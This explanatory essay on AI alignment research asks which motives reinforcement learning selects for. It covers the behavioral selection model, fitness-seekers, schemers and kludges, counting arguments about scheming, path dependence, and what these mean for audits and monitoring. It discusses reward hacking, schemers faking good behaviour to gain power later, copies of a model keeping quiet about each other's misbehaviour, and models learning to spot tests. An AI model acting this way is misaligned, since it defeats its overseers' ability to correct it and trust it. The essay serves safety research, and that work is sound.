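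Jose and Stastny's handful of runs is good evidence that models can hack equally often and still differ in character, and that the text a model was trained on before RL can cause the difference. It is much weaker evidence about how often each character appears, or whether stronger optimization would make separate runs more alike. Answering those questions would take many seeds at several strengths of optimization, which none of these RL studies had.

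Good results from only a few runs are especially easy to overrate. If five runs of a training recipe all turn out well, the share of runs that turn out badly could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. After two good runs, it could be as high as 78%. To show with the same confidence that the share is at most 5%, a developer would need 59 runs without a failure.

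## Which motives a reward can and cannot select

A developer can reason about which motives a reward is likely to favor without comparing many training runs. Training responds to what a model does, so it can strengthen a motive only through the behavior that motive causes. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) turn this idea into a method for working out which motives could survive training in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*.

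### How behavior selects motives

The method starts from *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside a model that affect its actions. For example, a robot's network might contain a circuit that makes it grab any trash in front of it. If grabbing trash earns a reward, RL strengthens the circuits that led to it, and the pattern gains influence. In principle, researchers could measure that influence by disabling the pattern and calculating how much the model's action probabilities change.

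A motive is a pattern that favors whatever actions the model expects to lead to some result X. X could be long-term power or a closing bracket after every opening one. Mallen and Shlegeris use motives to predict behavior and don't assume a network stores its goals in any particular place.

Next, they draw a diagram of causes and effects. For a simple coding agent it looks roughly like this:

actions → tests passed and reward model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term results

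To judge a motive, one finds what the model wants, X, on the diagram and asks whether a model that pursued X competently would also gain influence in *deployment*, the period when people put the model to work. A model that wants reward would, because reward leads to influence. So would a model that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist in the distant future, because it needs influence to bring that about. A model that wants to pass only the correct tests would gain less influence, because it gives up reward whenever a test is wrong.

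Whether a reward can select between two motives sometimes depends on the model's abilities. Suppose a model's motive is to get a high number in the log file that records its reward. If it can only do that by passing the tests, this motive earns as much reward as seeking the reward itself. But if the model learns to edit the log without changing the reward that training uses, the edits earn it nothing, and training starts to favor seeking the reward itself.

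### Three families that can earn full reward

Mallen and Shlegeris describe three families of motives that could earn the highest possible reward in this setup. *Fitness-seekers* want influence in deployment for its own sake, or want something that leads directly to it, such as reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) divides this family further. One kind of model wants the highest reward on the current episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward. Another cares only about the *return* on its current action:

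G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) discounts later rewards. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode, as it usually does for language models, return-seekers and episode-seekers behave alike. If rewards come at several steps, they can differ. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1.05 one step later is worth 0.945 now, so a return-seeker would take 1 immediately, while an episode-seeker would wait for the 1.05. A third kind seeks deployment and will give up reward if necessary.

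*Schemers* want something that deployment would help them get, and they pursue reward only as a means to it. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) uses the word for models that perform well in training in order to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. Their final goals could be almost anything, because power helps with nearly any long-term goal. A schemer's goal can also vary by situation. Mallen and Shlegeris mention Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model that rarely schemed but did so for animal welfare in some tests and for harmlessness in others.

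*Kludges* are collections of narrow drives that together earn full reward. For example, a model might want to pass the visible tests when it writes code and to please the user when it chats. Each drive has to match the reward only in the situations where it operates. Kludges do badly on unfamiliar tasks that none of their drives fit, so training on many kinds of task should favor more general motives, which it reinforces on every task. But if a developer uses only a handful of reward functions, one drive for each may be enough.

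Models from all three families could behave identically throughout training and still differ in deployment. Mallen and Shlegeris expect fitness-seekers to keep following whatever pressures they meet in deployment, and schemers to look for ways to gain power. Depending on its drives, a kludge might behave much as it did in training, or it might seek power too.

### When the intended values earn as much

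A model that wants to do what its developer intends belongs to none of these families. It earns full reward only if the reward never conflicts with the developer's intentions. When a coding test is wrong, an honest solution fails while a hack passes, so a model with the intended motive earns less reward. The developer can remove this conflict by correcting the test or by using an inoculation prompt that permits the hack.

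A flawed reward can erode some values and leave others intact. *What goals will AIs have?*, a survey of hypotheses about future models, considers a model trained to be both helpful and harmless. Refusing to assist with unethical schemes lowers the model's helpfulness score, so training pushes against that principle. Training doesn't push against the principle of never threatening to kill users, because following it doesn't lower the score. A value can also survive in a weaker form. A model told always to be honest might score higher if it interprets this as allowing true but misleading statements.

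The pressure could also change what the model believes rather than what it wants. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a well-meaning model that loses reward for not hard-coding the answer to a faulty test. Training might lead it to believe that its developers want hard-coded answers. It would then act like a model that wants to pass tests by any means, but it would presumably stop if the developers convinced it that they wanted something else.

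A model may keep the intended values through training even when those values don't earn the most reward. Smaller, unintended drives could make up the difference, as in a model that follows instructions nearly everywhere but games faulty tests. Training also usually stops well before the model reaches the behavior that earns the most reward.

### What more pressure removes

Mallen and Shlegeris compare their method to Bayesian inference, in which evidence updates a prior. A simple way to write the comparison is

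odds after training = odds before training · e^(s·d)

The odds are how likely one motive is relative to another, d is the difference in the average reward they earn, and s is how strongly training selects for reward. The formula has the same form as the one for the best policy under a KL penalty, with s in place of 1/β. If d is zero, the odds stay the same however large s becomes, just as the odds between correct answers stay the same in the filtered model.

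Suppose that 2% of a coding agent's tasks have faulty tests, and that scheming lowers a model's reward by 0.5% because it takes extra reasoning. The starting shares in the table are invented.

| Motive | Average reward | Share at s = 0 | s = 100 | s = 500 | s = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do what the developer intends | 0.980 | 90% | 56% | 0.05% | under 0.01% |
| Pass the tests (a kludge) | 1.000 | 6% | 28% | 66% | 67% |
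| Get reward (a fitness-seeker) | 1.000 | 3% | 14% | 33% | 33% |
| Gain power later (a schemer) | 0.995 | 1% | 3% | 0.9% | under 0.01% |

Stronger selection eliminates the intended motive and the schemer, which both earn less reward. The ratio of the kludge to the fitness-seeker stays at two to one throughout. The schemer's share rises before it falls, because the intended motive's share shrinks faster at first. A developer who raised the selection pressure moderately could therefore increase the risk of scheming.

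The Rashomon set includes all four motives at a tolerance of 0.03, excludes only the intended one at 0.01, and also excludes the schemer at 0.001. Correcting the faulty tests would make the intended motive tie for the highest reward and give it a share of about 91% at s = 2,000. With a sound reward, strong pressure is useful because it removes the schemer and keeps the intended motive.

Varied training situations can separate the kludge from the fitness-seeker when the two would otherwise earn equal reward. If the developer adds tasks on which the kludge earns less, so that its average reward falls by 0.01, its odds against the fitness-seeker at s = 500 go from 2 to 1 in favor to about 74 to 1 against. Moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels worked the same way. But variety doesn't always favor the intended motive, and in this case it favors the fitness-seeker.

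The burden of extra reasoning is harder to estimate. A schemer has to work out that earning reward serves its long-term goal, and it has to keep checking whether the time has come to stop cooperating. Carlsmith suggests that developers could increase this burden by putting models under time pressure, making them reason in text that people can read, or making traps hard to distinguish from real opportunities to escape. A schemer that mistakes a trap for an opportunity may reveal itself, and further training could then remove the motive. But Carlsmith concedes that the burden could be too small to matter compared with everything else that affects training.

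Scheming might also fade during training without any loss of reward. Redwood Research points out that a schemer needs some computation that amounts to "seek reward only while this serves my goal." If seeking reward always serves the goal during training, checking that condition never changes the model's behavior. The check may then disappear, leaving a model that just seeks reward. Reward alone can't cause this, because the model earns the same amount with or without the check. Some other tendency of training would have to cause it, such as a bias toward simpler networks.

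In practice, d may be close to zero because the motives rarely conflict. *What goals will AIs have?* notes that training has a finite number of steps, so a conflict that almost never occurs may have no effect. Mallen and Shlegeris also think that many current models finish training without trying some hacks that would have been rewarded, and so stay closer to their pretrained behavior. They expect the influence of pretraining to shrink as developers do more RL, but not every influence of this kind will. A preference for simple motives, for example, could last throughout training.

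### Counting the possible goals

When several motives earn the same reward, which one training produces depends on the prior, and nobody has measured the prior over motives. One response is to count the possible models with each kind of motive. Carlsmith calls the simplest version of this the strict counting argument. In this argument, possible schemers far outnumber non-schemers, because a schemer can earn high reward with almost any long-term goal, while a non-schemer needs a fairly specific one. Training will therefore probably produce a schemer unless something favors the alternatives.

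Carlsmith doesn't rely on this version because it treats every possible model as equally likely. Even if a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may eat Mexican food because he prefers it. The count also leaves out how much training can narrow the options. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every goal that isn't schemer-like. If each training step can halve the number of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to offset that ratio, and large training runs have far more steps.

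The second point holds only if the steps favor non-schemers. In the formula above, a reward advantage of 0.01 overcomes odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 once s reaches about 6,900, but with no advantage, no value of s is large enough. Carlsmith's example shows that a large count needn't matter if scheming lowers reward, so the example depends on the same uncertain estimate of how much the extra reasoning lowers reward.

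Carlsmith finds a "hazy" version of the argument persuasive. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone gives a strong reason why training would avoid it. Based on this and other considerations, Carlsmith estimates about a 25% chance of scheming in a model that understands its situation, pursues goals coherently, is somewhat more capable than people, and was trained with ordinary methods.

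Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. They describe a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. A rule that gets those 992 right could give any answers to the others, so nearly every rule that fits the examples is useless on new problems. Yet networks trained this way learn to add. Researchers have found networks that fit their training data and fail elsewhere by deliberately rewarding failure on new data. In one experiment, ordinary training avoided these bad networks even though their weights were close to those of a normally trained network that was 98.5% accurate on new data.

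Belrose and Pope think it is a mistake to assume that each possibility is equally likely, because the result then depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If there are 999 schemer-like goals and one other goal, counting goals gives a 99.9% chance of scheming, but counting two outcomes, schemer and non-schemer, gives 50%. They apply the same objection to the hazy version of the counting argument and put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

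They also doubt that models have definite goals to count. A frog that snaps at flies might be after flies or small black dots. They think there is no fact of the matter about which it is after if nearly all such dots are flies. But the difference could matter if the environment changed. In the sense used here, two frogs have different motives if only one would keep snapping at dots it could tell weren't flies.

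A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay defends counting if the right things are counted. Simple rules correspond to more settings of a network's weights than complicated ones, so we can predict by counting weight settings that networks will learn to add. The commenter argues that the same kind of count still favors scheming, because a complete description of a model with an arbitrary goal can leave the goal's details to chance, while a description of a helpful model must specify them. Another participant objects that if simplicity sets the probabilities, it's unclear what the counting adds. That seems only partly right to me. Adding up the probabilities of many schemer-like goals is still a kind of counting, but the result depends on those probabilities.

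*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. Someone draws a random straight line across a circle. The probability that the part inside the circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle depends on what "random" means. It is 1/3 if they choose two points on the edge, 1/2 if they choose a point along a radius, and 1/4 if they choose the midpoint of the part inside from anywhere in the circle. The probability has no single value unless we know how the line was drawn, and the essay argues that the same is true for a "random" AI goal.

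A commenter responds that friendly goals would be a tiny fraction of the possible goals on almost any way of dividing them up. The essay's author answers that very few of the DNA sequences that would produce something as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but thinks the evidence is weaker the further the count is from how training works.

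The addition example shows that a uniform count over rules is a bad guide to what networks learn. It doesn't show that training avoids schemers, because a capable schemer would also do well on new problems of the same kind. To show that, Belrose and Pope need evidence about which functions training actually produces. They offer some, including that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behavior sharply in response to subtle signs that it could get away with something. This evidence is suggestive, but much too weak to support a figure as low as 0.1%. Jose and Stastny's experiments are a more direct way to study the prior than either side's counting. In them, models that learned the same hacks differed in character depending on the documents they had been trained on earlier.

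### Whether the path matters

The formula above leaves out the order in which a model learns things. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, contrasts low and high path dependence in training. If path dependence is low, similar runs end up with essentially the same model because training finds the simplest solution that fits the data. If it is high, early differences lead to different models, so predicting the result requires following the steps of training. Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence but thought the truth could lie anywhere between the two.

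Hubinger cites two kinds of evidence for high path dependence, the 100 copies of BERT that scored alike but handled word order differently and the RL setups that succeed in one run and fail in the next. The evidence for low path dependence includes *grokking*, in which a network trained on arithmetic gets new problems wrong for a long time and then settles on an exact method. In other experiments, gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting weights in small steps, reached a given solution about as often as drawing random weights and keeping those that fit the data would.

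The evidence for low path dependence is less informative about motives than about skills. Further training can lead different runs to the same answer in arithmetic because only one answer is right. When several motives earn the same reward, the reward doesn't favor one of them in this way, so separate runs could produce models that do a task the same way for different reasons.

Hubinger compares three kinds of model that would all perform perfectly, even in very demanding training. The first has the developer's goals built in. The second's goal is to find out what the developer wants and do it. The third, a schemer, has some other goal and does what the developer wants only to get through training.

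If the path of training matters, the outcome depends on what the model learns first. To become the first kind, a model has to acquire nearly perfect goals before it understands that it is in training. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely for complicated goals, because each small improvement to the goals adds less reward than the last, while learning about the world still adds a lot. The second kind avoids that problem by using what it knows about the developer's wishes. But it still has to identify exactly whose wishes count, and it loses reward each time it gets this slightly wrong. Similarly, a duckling finds its mother by following the first thing it sees, which fails if a person hatched the egg. A schemer doesn't need these corrections, because it already has a reason to do whatever training rewards.

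Carlsmith examines a similar story, in which training turns a model into a schemer because that is the shortest route to full reward. Since so many goals lead to scheming, one of them may be close to whatever goal the model already has. A model that wants gold coins in the current episode might need only a small change to want them for all time. But gradient descent takes small steps, and each has to improve the reward. Caring about coins slightly further into the future may not raise the reward until the model cares enough about the future to scheme. The intended goal may also be close to the model's current one, because training has been pushing the model toward it from the start.

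Path dependence can also keep a model from developing a bad motive. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a model that tries a hack early in training, gets caught a few times and never tries it again, although a subtler version would have earned more reward. More training wouldn't undo this, because the model no longer makes the attempts that would lead it to the higher reward. They acknowledge that their method predicts little if training mostly works this way.

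### What each outcome would mean for developers

If separate runs converge on the same motives, developers can learn a lot about the other models by carefully auditing one. It would be worth spending months on that audit because the findings would apply to the next run of the same recipe, although every run would also share the same flaws.

Shared motives would also affect the common safeguard of using one copy of a model to monitor another. Redwood Research expects a model that wants reward on its current episode to report a misbehaving copy, at least while people can still recognize the misbehavior, because the report may earn reward and the model doesn't care what happens to the other copy. A model that wants to stay deployed might keep quiet, since a report could lead developers to withdraw both copies.

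If training runs diverge, developers can train several models and keep the best, but they learn little about one run by auditing another. The benefit of choosing among models depends on which motives the tests can detect. Suppose that 100 runs produce 30 models with the intended values, 60 reward-seekers and 10 schemers, and that a test catches 90% of the reward-seekers and nothing else. Of the 46 models that pass, 65% have the intended values, up from 30%, but 22% are schemers, the hardest kind to detect, up from 10%.

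What Redwood Research calls an honest test might catch reward-seekers. Developers truthfully offer a model control over its own training in an isolated environment and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about its current reward should accept, even if it knows the developers may then not deploy it. A schemer or a model that wants to be deployed would decline. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and training models to pass it could teach them only to decline the offer.

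The hardest case for developers is when models with different motives behave the same way. If schemers and well-meaning models both pass a certain kind of test 99% of the time, passing any number of these tests doesn't change the odds that a model is a schemer. To tell them apart, developers would need situations in which the motives lead to different actions, or a way to examine the model's internal workings. Mallen and Shlegeris think a model would find it harder to disguise its internal computations than its behavior, but they warn that current methods for reading those computations may become unreliable if developers train models against them.

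The same problem applies to behavioral tests. If a developer keeps changing the training until a model passes a test, the test becomes part of the selection, and the model may learn to recognize tests instead of changing its motives. Mallen and Shlegeris suspect that this happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Motives may also shift after the last test. For instance, if all deployed copies of a model read from and write to a shared memory, ideas that spread through it could change how every copy behaves, and an audit done before deployment would miss this.
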